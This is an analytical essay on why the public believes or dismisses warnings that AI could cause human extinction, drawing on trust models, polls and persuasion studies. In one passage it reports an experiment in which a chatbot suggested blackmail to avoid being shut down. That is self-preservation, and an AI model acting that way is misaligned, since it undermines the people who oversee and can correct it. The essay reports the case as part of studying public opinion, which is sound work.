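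The model is crude. Merdes and colleagues accept that real people do not choose what to say at random, but defend the assumption that they do as a simple way to represent a listener who knows little about a stranger's mind. The assumption that reliable messengers are always right is harder to defend for warnings of extinction, since a sincere and well-informed expert could easily be mistaken. The model also treats a warning as either true or false, although many people who warn of extinction mean that it is possible, not that it will happen.

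The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a related model in which listeners can decide that a source tends to say the opposite of the truth. In this model, an extinction warning from a distrusted company could make people less worried, but only if they thought the company was more likely to warn of extinction when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. That is a much stronger belief than thinking the company would give the warning either way.

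### Do people really trust a messenger less after an unlikely claim?

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested Bovens and Hartmann's prediction on 100 people from Britain and the United States. They asked how likely the British stock market was to fall by more than 30% within six months. Although participants had just read that the historical figure was 5%, their average answer was 29%. They rated the reliability of economists at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then read that one economist was "completely certain" of a crash. As the model predicts, participants thought a crash more likely than before and the economist less reliable. (Trust recovered when other economists agreed, but that concerns several messengers at once.)

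Another scenario used a claim that people already thought likely, that Norway's salmon population would grow over the next five years. When a biologist was completely certain that it would, the average rating of the biologist's reliability rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, and ratings did not change significantly over the whole scenario. Madsen and colleagues had predicted no change, but the model implies a rise unless unreliable biologists would also be very likely to make this claim. They did not ask participants how often an unreliable expert would make either claim, so the study tests the direction of the change in trust but not its size. A market crash that people think 29% likely is also far more believable than human extinction.

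Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found the same pattern with claims about everyday matters. People thought a source less reliable after it made an unexpected claim, and a source's reliability also affected how convincing they found its claims. One claim, attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough.

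Collins and colleagues contrast this with the elaboration likelihood model, in which a good source and a good argument each add something when people think carefully. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so a famous scientist's name should raise belief in some claims more than in others. An experiment could test this by attaching the same name to a mild warning about AI and to an extinction warning, and measuring trust in the scientist before and after.

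### Are people readier to believe a warning of danger?

Other researchers who start from evolution expect people to believe warnings more readily than other messages. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compare people to smoke detectors, which it makes sense to set to be too sensitive because a false alarm is a nuisance but a missed fire can kill. Similarly, our ancestors lost little by wrongly believing that a plant was poisonous, but could die by wrongly doubting it. The consequences of being wrong about benefits were less lopsided, so Fessler and colleagues expect natural selection to have made people more credulous about hazards. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, a later paper on the same bias, treats it as compatible with epistemic vigilance. People consider who is speaking, but should believe a warning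 more readily than good news from the same speaker.

To test this, Fessler and colleagues wrote each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. For example, the same statistic can describe the few people an activity harms or the many it helps. They told volunteers that the statements came from the news and asked how true each seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, 202 people gave statements about hazards an average rating of 4.74 and statements about benefits 4.34. In a second study with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

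People who saw the world as dangerous were slightly more likely to believe claims about hazards, but no more likely to believe claims about benefits. Fessler and colleagues could not tell whether a sense of danger makes people believe warnings or believing warnings makes people sense danger. Either way, the result suggests that people who already see threats around them will be the most likely to believe an extinction warning.

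Fessler and colleagues also looked at which beliefs spread. Student judges found hazards about three times as often as benefits in urban legends, and about one and a half times as often in supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures. But people might repeat a frightening story because it is memorable, without being more inclined to believe it, and Fessler and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. Urban legends are also false by definition. If false alarms are so common, a careful listener has reason to expect unreliable people to give warnings often, which makes each warning weaker evidence in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

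The people who give warnings may benefit too. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed Americans pairs of texts about the same product by two authors. The texts contained nearly the same information, but one mentioned a danger where the other said something neutral. In a pair about a trek in the Amazon, for example, one text mentioned leeches that could burn the hikers' feet, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers.

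Of the 111 people whose answers counted, 73% thought the author who mentioned leeches was more competent, and 22% chose the other author. When one author warned that a computer program could damage the hard disk, 69% chose that author and 26% chose the other. The gap was smaller for a recipe for wildebeest stew, at 56% to 41%, but the share who chose the author who gave the warning was still significantly higher than the one in three that Boyer and Parren expected by chance. The results were similar when the second author said something negative but harmless, so the advantage came from mentioning danger and not just from sounding critical.

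The advantage seems to have depended on comparison with an author who gave no warning, because people who had not yet seen the second text found the first about equally useful whether or not it mentioned a danger. They also thought the author who gave the warning was less pleasant and, on the whole, no more honest. If this carries over to AI, people who hear one company chief warn of extinction and another say nothing about it should think the first is more competent, but not trust that person's motives any more.

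Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts the opposite for an implausible claim, which makes people trust the messenger less. But the threats Boyer and Parren used, such as leeches in the Amazon, were plausible. They chose familiar products because they thought people in a study would reject outlandish claims "out of hand". They suspect that more serious threats might have at least as strong an effect if people believe in them. The two predictions are therefore compatible. Someone who already finds extinction by AI fairly plausible may think better of a person who warns of it, while someone who finds it absurd thinks worse of them.

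A readiness to believe in danger could also raise the prior belief, but Fessler and colleagues found a difference of only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. If this readiness doubled a listener's prior from 1% to 2%, the warning in the first example above would raise belief to 15% instead of 8%, and the listener would still think the warning was probably false.

The smoke-detector argument also applies less well to extinction than to a poisonous plant. Someone who believes that a plant is poisonous can avoid eating it, but believing that AI will kill everyone makes one person no safer, because any protection depends on what governments and companies do. The bias might still apply if people respond to anything that sounds dangerous, without working out whether believing it would help them. Fessler and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this, because they did not vary whether people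 could do anything about the hazard.

### What would agreement without action look like?

People who accept an extinction warning on experts' word hold a reflective belief, the kind that Mercier expects to have little effect on behaviour. One of his examples is belief in hell. He thinks Christians cannot believe in hell the way they believe in a desk they can see, because then no small sinful pleasure would seem worth the risk of eternal punishment. Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers treat extinction by AI as a distant prospect, "much like being sent to hell by a vengeful God".

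The theory predicts that the public will tell pollsters that AI could cause human extinction and then carry on as before, paying into their pensions and using chatbots. They would rarely mention AI if asked what worried them most. They might agree with the warning easily, because agreeing with a pollster commits them to nothing and Mercier expects people to be less vigilant when little is at stake. If so, they should become harder to convince once accepting the warning would mean paying higher prices or giving up a useful product.

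People who agree with the warning may also understand it only vaguely. According to Sperber and colleagues, when a revered authority says something that followers would reject from anyone else, they accept it without fully understanding it, because rejecting it would mean doubting the authority. They leave the authority to explain what it means. Admirers of a famous scientist might accept an extinction warning this way. Asking them how AI could kill everyone, and what they would expect to see beforehand, would show how much they had understood.

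Inaction alone would not prove that a belief was only reflective. A person might feel real fear but see nothing useful to do, as Mercier allows, or might think extinction possible but too unlikely to change their plans. A fairer test would be to offer people something easy and relevant to do, and compare those who accept the warning on an expert's word with those who have seen an AI system do something alarming. If both groups thought extinction equally likely but those relying on an expert did less, the result would support Mercier's distinction.

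Reflective agreement could still matter politically. Mercier says reflective beliefs can have dramatic consequences for a society when many people hold them, even if the beliefs make no difference to the people themselves. Voting for a candidate who promises to regulate AI takes little effort and doesn't require fear, so a belief that had no effect on how people lived might still affect how they voted.

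## How have audiences responded to extinction warnings?

The listener in the earlier example, who gave extinction by AI a 1% chance, was less worried than most Americans. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

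The plausibility gap is wide for that 22%, but for everyone else it depends on who is giving the warning. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios all reported this. People who call the risk "significant" may already agree with Hubinger, or be more worried than he is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most of the public is far from agreeing with them.

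The poll answers are hard to compare with a forecast, though. *Politico*'s question had no deadline, so someone who expects a moderate danger in two hundred years could have given the same answer as someone who expects it in ten. And someone who says it is almost certain that AI could destroy humanity may mean only that it is possible.

### How much depends on the question?

The share of Americans who seem worried varies widely with what pollsters ask. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll for the American magazine The Argument, 27% of voters thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival.

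| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, February to March 2026 | A technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
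| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of this range probably comes from differences in how strong the claim is. People can agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival without believing it will ever kill anybody. Answers about concern are also hard to interpret, because people can be concerned about something they think likely or about something unlikely that would be terrible.

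Answers about likelihood can also be imprecise. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine ways humanity might end, and 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to end it, while 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Few of that 25% can be expecting aliens, so some of the people who call extinction by AI "somewhat likely" may also mean only that they can imagine it.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys on the broader question of whether people see AI as good or bad. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. All five surveys still found more people negative than positive, which suggests that the direction of opinion is more reliable than any single percentage. The polls on extinction differ on whether a majority of people are worried, but they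 all show that at least a large minority are.

People believe extinction warnings more than we would expect if they were comparing them only with the chatbot on their phone. Using AI may also make the warnings sound less absurd. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users may differ in other ways, such as age, so the comparison does not show that using AI made them worry.

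### What changed after Jacob Coxon resigned?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because, he wrote on X, neither company was acting responsibly. According to Landymore, he accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His posts went viral, and Hubinger gave his estimate a few days later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it.

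Vigilance theorists would expect people to believe someone like Coxon, because he gave up his job over the danger. But the polls cannot isolate his effect. *Politico*'s pollsters began work five days after he resigned, when people had also heard from much more famous figures. Quinnipiac's release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could have frightened people even if no one had resigned.

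It is also unclear how much opinion moved. Quinnipiac asked one question the same way before and after the resignation. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53%. On this question, opinion became more negative well before Coxon resigned and then changed little. Other surveys also found people uneasy before September. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April, 54% of people described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published three weeks before the resignation, reports that young adults' concern had kept rising.

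Harm in daily life is different from extinction. Someone could become frightened that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to help with their emails next week. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes closest to showing a trend in concern about extinction itself. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. The surveys were three years apart, so most of the rise among liberals could have happened before anyone had heard of Coxon.

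Conservatives had three years to hear the same warnings and did not become more worried, possibly because they trust different people. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that, in a poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. But the parties were closer on *Politico*'s question about AI destroying humanity, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

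*Politico*'s pollsters also asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of Americans thought these leaders believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Under the reliability model described earlier, the warnings should do little to persuade this 26%.

Two weeks later, 74% of people told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two polls suggest that many people distrust these leaders but still think their warnings are sincere. According to vigilance theory, people judge a speaker's benevolence topic by topic, so the two views are compatible. Distrust might make the warnings easier to believe, since people who think a company is careless can more readily imagine it building something dangerous. Pollsters would need to ask the same people both questions to find out.

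### Where does extinction rank among people's worries?

In YouGov's survey of early 2026, 41% of respondents were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. When YouGov asked about possible causes of extinction in 2023, 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were likely to wipe out humanity, 67% thought world war was, and 44% thought AI was.

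Many people also think about the danger differently from those who give the warnings. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents. Both could lead to extinction, but Hubinger and Coxon's former colleagues worry a great deal about the second. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

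*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could rate every issue as important. When The Argument's poll asked voters to choose their top two issues, only 6% included AI.

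That poll, which finished in early June, is the best evidence on how belief relates to priority because the same people answered both questions. Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as one of the most important issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought it likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. The difference of about two points means that roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of all voters. Because of rounding, the true figure for those who thought extinction likely could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

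### Do warnings change minds when people hear them?

The earliest of these studies is from 2023, before the Center for AI Safety's statement. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults, divided them into ten groups of 50, and gave each group one news article or video about the danger. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

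The study had no control group. Everyone answered the same question before and after an alarming story, minutes apart, and some may have guessed how their answer was expected to change. Georgiadis did not check whether the effect lasted. She recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and a commenter warned that its American users are more liberal and better educated than the American public.

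A CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective, and the commenter Geoffrey Miller thought Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain why. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. The videos and articles differed in too many ways for the study to show whether Hawking's reputation made the difference.

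Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published much larger experiments in 2025. Across three of them, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as discrimination, or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about the immediate harms.

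Mercier would expect headlines, like advertisements, to work mainly when they fit what people already believe. Either many participants already found AI catastrophe plausible enough, or headlines can do more than he expects. The polls make the first explanation more likely. The experiments also cast doubt on a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing.

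Explanations also seem to work, although the evidence is thinner. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans to each read one of four texts, which took about three minutes. One listed experts who were worried, another explained why an AI might pursue its goals in harmful ways, a third compared superintelligence to something more familiar, and a fourth told a story about people gradually losing control. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was self-reported and 20 of the participants were friends and family. The story did best, but the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant, so the study cannot show whether citing worried experts persuades people more or less than giving reasons.

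A more intensive test took place at Harvard in March 2026, at a public event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book that included a talk, a conversation between two sides and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity if its development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

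These people had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and half of them started out thinking that disaster was at least as likely as not. Their estimates were also conditional on nobody slowing AI down. Someone who expected governments to step in could sensibly answer 70% here and still put the actual chance of disaster much lower. So the figures are weak evidence of what the public would think after the same talk.

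Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts, none raised them and 20% lowered them. Both vigilance theory and persuasion science would predict this, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. The result doesn't show how much of the change came from the arguments, the speakers' reputations, or the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people.

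### Which messages would people act on?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20–21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which hopes to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI.

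The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A participant therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside varying sets of other messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, as they can when a pollster asks about one issue at a time.

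Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's summary, this held for every demographic group, but in the detailed results existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth out of six for people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme generally mattered more than the way it made its case.

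The test is more limited than its title suggests. It ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-scoring theme might persuade some people to act if they saw it alone. Participants said which messages they found compelling, but the test did not measure actions such as signing a petition. It also included only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the possible warnings, and one bad message can lower a whole theme's score. This happened with mental health, where participants disliked a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

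Above all, the test did not ask whether people believed the messages. Someone who was sure that AI might kill everyone could still find a message about jobs more compelling, because losing a job is easier to imagine and more likely to happen to them soon. The result is therefore compatible with the polls in which most people see a serious risk of extinction.

### Why do so few people act on the warning?

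Disbelief is the simplest explanation, and it fits the fifth of Americans who see almost no risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think people underestimate how quickly compounding growth adds up, so stories about AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic. But disbelief cannot explain why the believers in The Argument's poll cared so little about AI as an issue. If it were the main obstacle, they should have given AI a noticeably higher priority.

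Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on people's reluctance to think about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, and avoid or dismiss the reminder. They concede that they have no direct evidence that AI warnings have this effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own results count against the idea that extinction messages do worse because they remind people of death. Weapons of mass destruction are at least as strong a reminder, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children also did well, although focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They say it succeeded because its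 audience knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is a good explanation, but it suggests that familiarity matters more than reminders of death.

In experiments, too, people who read or watched warnings became more concerned. But participants in an experiment have agreed to look at the material, while in ordinary life people who would rather not think about death can scroll past it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. People may have been avoiding the subject, or they may have found it dull or far-fetched.

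Extinction's low relevance to daily life fits more of the evidence. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Few people can picture their own extinction that clearly. But weapons of mass destruction are also remote from most people's lives, so relevance alone does not explain why they beat extinction in Seismic's test.

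The last possibility is Mercier's, that people hold the belief reflectively, so it has little effect on what they do. SmarterArticles emphasizes that in the Yahoo News survey, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent extinction. Seismic's test is better, because signing a petition is easy and relevant, and the warning still came last.

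People are more willing to support rules on AI than to make it a priority. In *Politico*'s poll, 48% wanted to pause development, and in Quinnipiac's, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Mercier would expect reflective beliefs to show up in answers like these, which take no effort to give.

Low relevance and reflective belief are hard to tell apart with polls like these, because both predict that people will agree with the warning but rank other issues above it. Repeating The Argument's question would help to test the low-relevance explanation, because the events of September kept extinction in the news for weeks without making it any more a part of most people's daily lives. If believers now rank AI much higher than they did in June, low relevance was not why they ranked it low then, and they may just not have been thinking about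 it.

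## Can trusted intermediaries make the warning believable?

According to epistemic vigilance theory, listeners can still accept a claim they find implausible if the speaker has a good argument or if they trust the speaker enough. A stranger can hardly earn that much trust in a short news item. Some campaigners have therefore turned to trusted intermediaries, people the audience already trusts who pass on or endorse others' claims. An intermediary might be a friend, a family doctor, a priest or a favourite YouTuber.

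### What can a friend or a priest add?

People may believe that an intermediary is benevolent when they doubt that a technologist is. In September 2026, about a quarter of Americans thought that AI leaders' warnings were marketing. Few would suspect a priest of trying to sell AI, and a priest who misleads his parishioners has to face them the next Sunday. Sperber and colleagues point out that people who deal with one another repeatedly can lose more from a damaged reputation than they would gain by lying.

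People can also question their friends. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that with friends, family and colleagues, people mostly change their minds when they should. He thinks they ignore so much of what they hear elsewhere because they often can't tell where it came from or argue with whoever is trying to convince them.

Trusted intermediaries may not be competent to judge the warning. A priest usually knows no more about AI than his parishioners do, and good intentions don't make up for that. In March 2020, Harkness complained that intelligent people were sharing dangerous nonsense about avoiding COVID-19 and attributing it to Stanford Hospital or Taiwan. The senders presumably meant well, but they had not checked the advice or its source.

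So how much an intermediary adds depends on what he knows about the researcher. If he only repeats what she said, his listeners learn that the warning exists, but if he has good reason to trust her, he can also vouch for her. The reliability model gives a rough estimate of the effect of vouching. In the earlier example, one warning raised the listener's belief from 1% to about 8%. If a doctor's word had first raised the listener's trust in the researcher from 70% to 95%, the same warning would have raised that belief to 39%, and the listener would still think the warning was probably false.

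### What happens to a warning as people pass it on?

Sperber and colleagues are less optimistic about claims that spread through a whole population. Often each person accepts the claim because they trust whoever told them, who in turn trusted someone else. Even if everyone has good reasons for their trust, those reasons are imperfect, so the longer the chain, the less confidence the last listener should have in the original source.

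Suppose the warning reaches our listener through three people in turn, and the listener gives each a 90% chance of passing it on faithfully. A garbled warning is no better evidence than one from an unreliable messenger. The chance that the source is reliable and the warning arrives intact is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 51%. The listener's belief should rise from 1% to about 4%, half as far as if they had heard the researcher directly.

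Intermediaries can also change a claim when they repeat it. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the British campaign group ControlAI, opens with "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". If this refers to the statement, it turns a comparison of priorities into a comparison of risks.

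The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a more deliberate example. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Viewers who repeated the title to friends passed on a different story from the one most readers of the paper would have told.

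Trust in an intermediary can also produce agreement without much belief. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people often go along with their group's accepted views because disagreeing would make them awkward company, without committing themselves to whether those views are true. A congregation might agree with its priest about AI in this way. More agreement of this kind might change poll results but little else.

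### When do several messengers count for more than one?

People usually hear a warning more than once. In the reliability model, several warnings can be far more convincing than one if the messengers are independent. Independence here means that if you already knew whether the danger was real, one messenger's warning would not help you predict whether the others would give it.

With the numbers used so far, a messenger gives the warning 79% of the time if the danger is real and 9% of the time if it is not. Each independent warning therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.79 / 0.09, or about 8.8. The listener's odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 9 to 99 after one warning, 77 to 99 after two and 676 to 99 after three.

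| What the listener hears | Belief afterwards (1% before) | Trust in whoever first gave the warning (70% before) |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 8% | 7% |
| Two independent warnings | 44% | 39% |
| Three independent warnings | 87% | 77% |
| Three warnings that may all repeat one source (10% chance) | 35% | 31% |
| Three warnings that certainly repeat one source | 8% | 7% |

Three independent messengers can persuade someone who at first found the claim absurd, and that person ends up trusting them more than before. This fits the earlier experiment on a stock market crash, in which people trusted the first economist again once others agreed with him.

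If two friends have only repeated what a scientist said, their warnings add no evidence to hers, because they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. In the model, even a little suspicion of copying undoes the advantage of hearing the warning from several people. If the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that all three warnings come from one source, belief reaches only 35%, and at 50% it reaches about 12%. When the danger is not real, three independent people would all give the warning less than once in a thousand times, whereas a single unreliable source with two people repeating it would produce the same three warnings 9% of the time. Copying therefore soon becomes the more likely explanation when everybody seems to be making an implausible claim.

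Sperber and colleagues call people's vigilance "short-sighted". They suggest that people notice when others are copying a belief if the copying is blatant, as it often is in conversation, but miss it when beliefs spread across a society. They also cite Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who argue that humans evolved a bias towards whatever most of their community thinks. Either idea implies that a warning can gain credibility simply because many people repeat it.

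### Are the people who warn about AI independent?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 soon led others to speak out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts and reported that Coxon had prompted people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would lose control of AI irreversibly and very soon.

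Coxon prompted these people to speak, but they may have formed their beliefs independently of him. Someone at DeepMind who had privately worried for years and took the chance to say so was giving their own opinion. Staff at competing companies also work with different unreleased models, so what they have seen is partly independent.

Their reasoning may be much less independent. Researchers at these companies read the same papers and change employers, as Coxon did in moving between OpenAI and Anthropic. If an argument they all rely on is mistaken, they will all be wrong, even if nobody copied anyone else. A listener who doesn't know how much of their reasoning they share can't tell whether nine warnings should count as nine pieces of evidence or closer to one.

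Coxon was partly an intermediary. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public has been hearing fewer warnings than it should. But the public hears about those fears only through him, so whether people believe them depends on how credible they find him.

In the model, each messenger either gives the warning or says that the danger isn't real. If three experts have given the warning and a fourth, independent expert denies the danger, the listener's belief should fall from 87% to 61%. A second denial takes it down to 27%. The listener therefore needs to know what share of experts agree, and a list of worried experts doesn't show that. In spring 2026, before Coxon resigned, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry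 saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

The 2023 statement had a long list of signatories, but like other open letters, it did not show how many experts had seen it and declined to sign. A survey of a whole profession would also count the experts who did not endorse the warning.

### Do people follow the opinion leaders they know?

Persuasion researchers became interested in intermediaries before anyone had a theory of vigilance. In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential campaign, and they published the results in 1944. They had meant to study the effect of newspapers and radio, but conversation seemed to matter more. They suggested that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", people who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else. Trippenbach and colleagues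 note that researchers in several other countries have observed the same thing, and that others have extended the idea to social media.

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld took the idea further in a 1955 book about women in Decatur, Illinois. They found that opinion leaders were much like the people they influenced, and that a woman whose friends asked her about fashion was not usually the one they asked about politics. Vigilance theorists would expect the second finding, since they think people judge competence topic by topic. It also suggests that a priest might be the wrong person to deliver a warning about AI. In many communities, people would be more likely to ask a neighbour who uses AI at work.

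These studies relied heavily on what people remembered of their conversations. Friends tend to have similar views, so some of what looked like influence may have been existing agreement. The topics were also ordinary, such as which candidate to vote for or what to wear. An opinion leader who can sway a friend's choice between two familiar candidates may have much less success with a claim the friend finds absurd.

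### Can a whole profession change people's minds?

The best evidence that a trusted group can change what people do comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every Czech doctor has to join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or planned to be. They then asked 2,101 adults to guess these figures, and the most common guess was that half of doctors trusted the vaccines.

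In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were only about 5 percentage points higher than the other group's. But from July, when every adult could get a vaccine, the group that had seen the charts was 3.5 to 4.4 points more likely to have had one, and the gap lasted until the study ended in November. The increase was equal to 13–16% of those who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. The researchers checked what people said about their vaccination against official certificates and found no sign that the charts had led them to lie.

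This is an impressive result for three charts. Czech doctors had also acted on what they said, since 88% of them got vaccinated. But their claim was much easier to believe than a warning of extinction by AI. About 65% of Czechs were already willing to have the vaccine, and 70–75% of the group that saw no charts had it by the summer and autumn. Doctors are recognised experts on vaccines, and a person who believed them could book an appointment. No comparable profession certifies people to judge the risk of extinction, and a person who believes the warning has no similarly simple way to act on it.

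Messages about climate change are a closer comparison, because the danger is global and one person can do little about it. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. They reported effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

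The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the range above about 68% of people who had not seen it. Belief in climate change and its human causes rose by only 0.06 to 0.10, enough to move the same person above at most about 54%. Worry rose by 0.05, which could have been chance, and support for public action did not rise directly. Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

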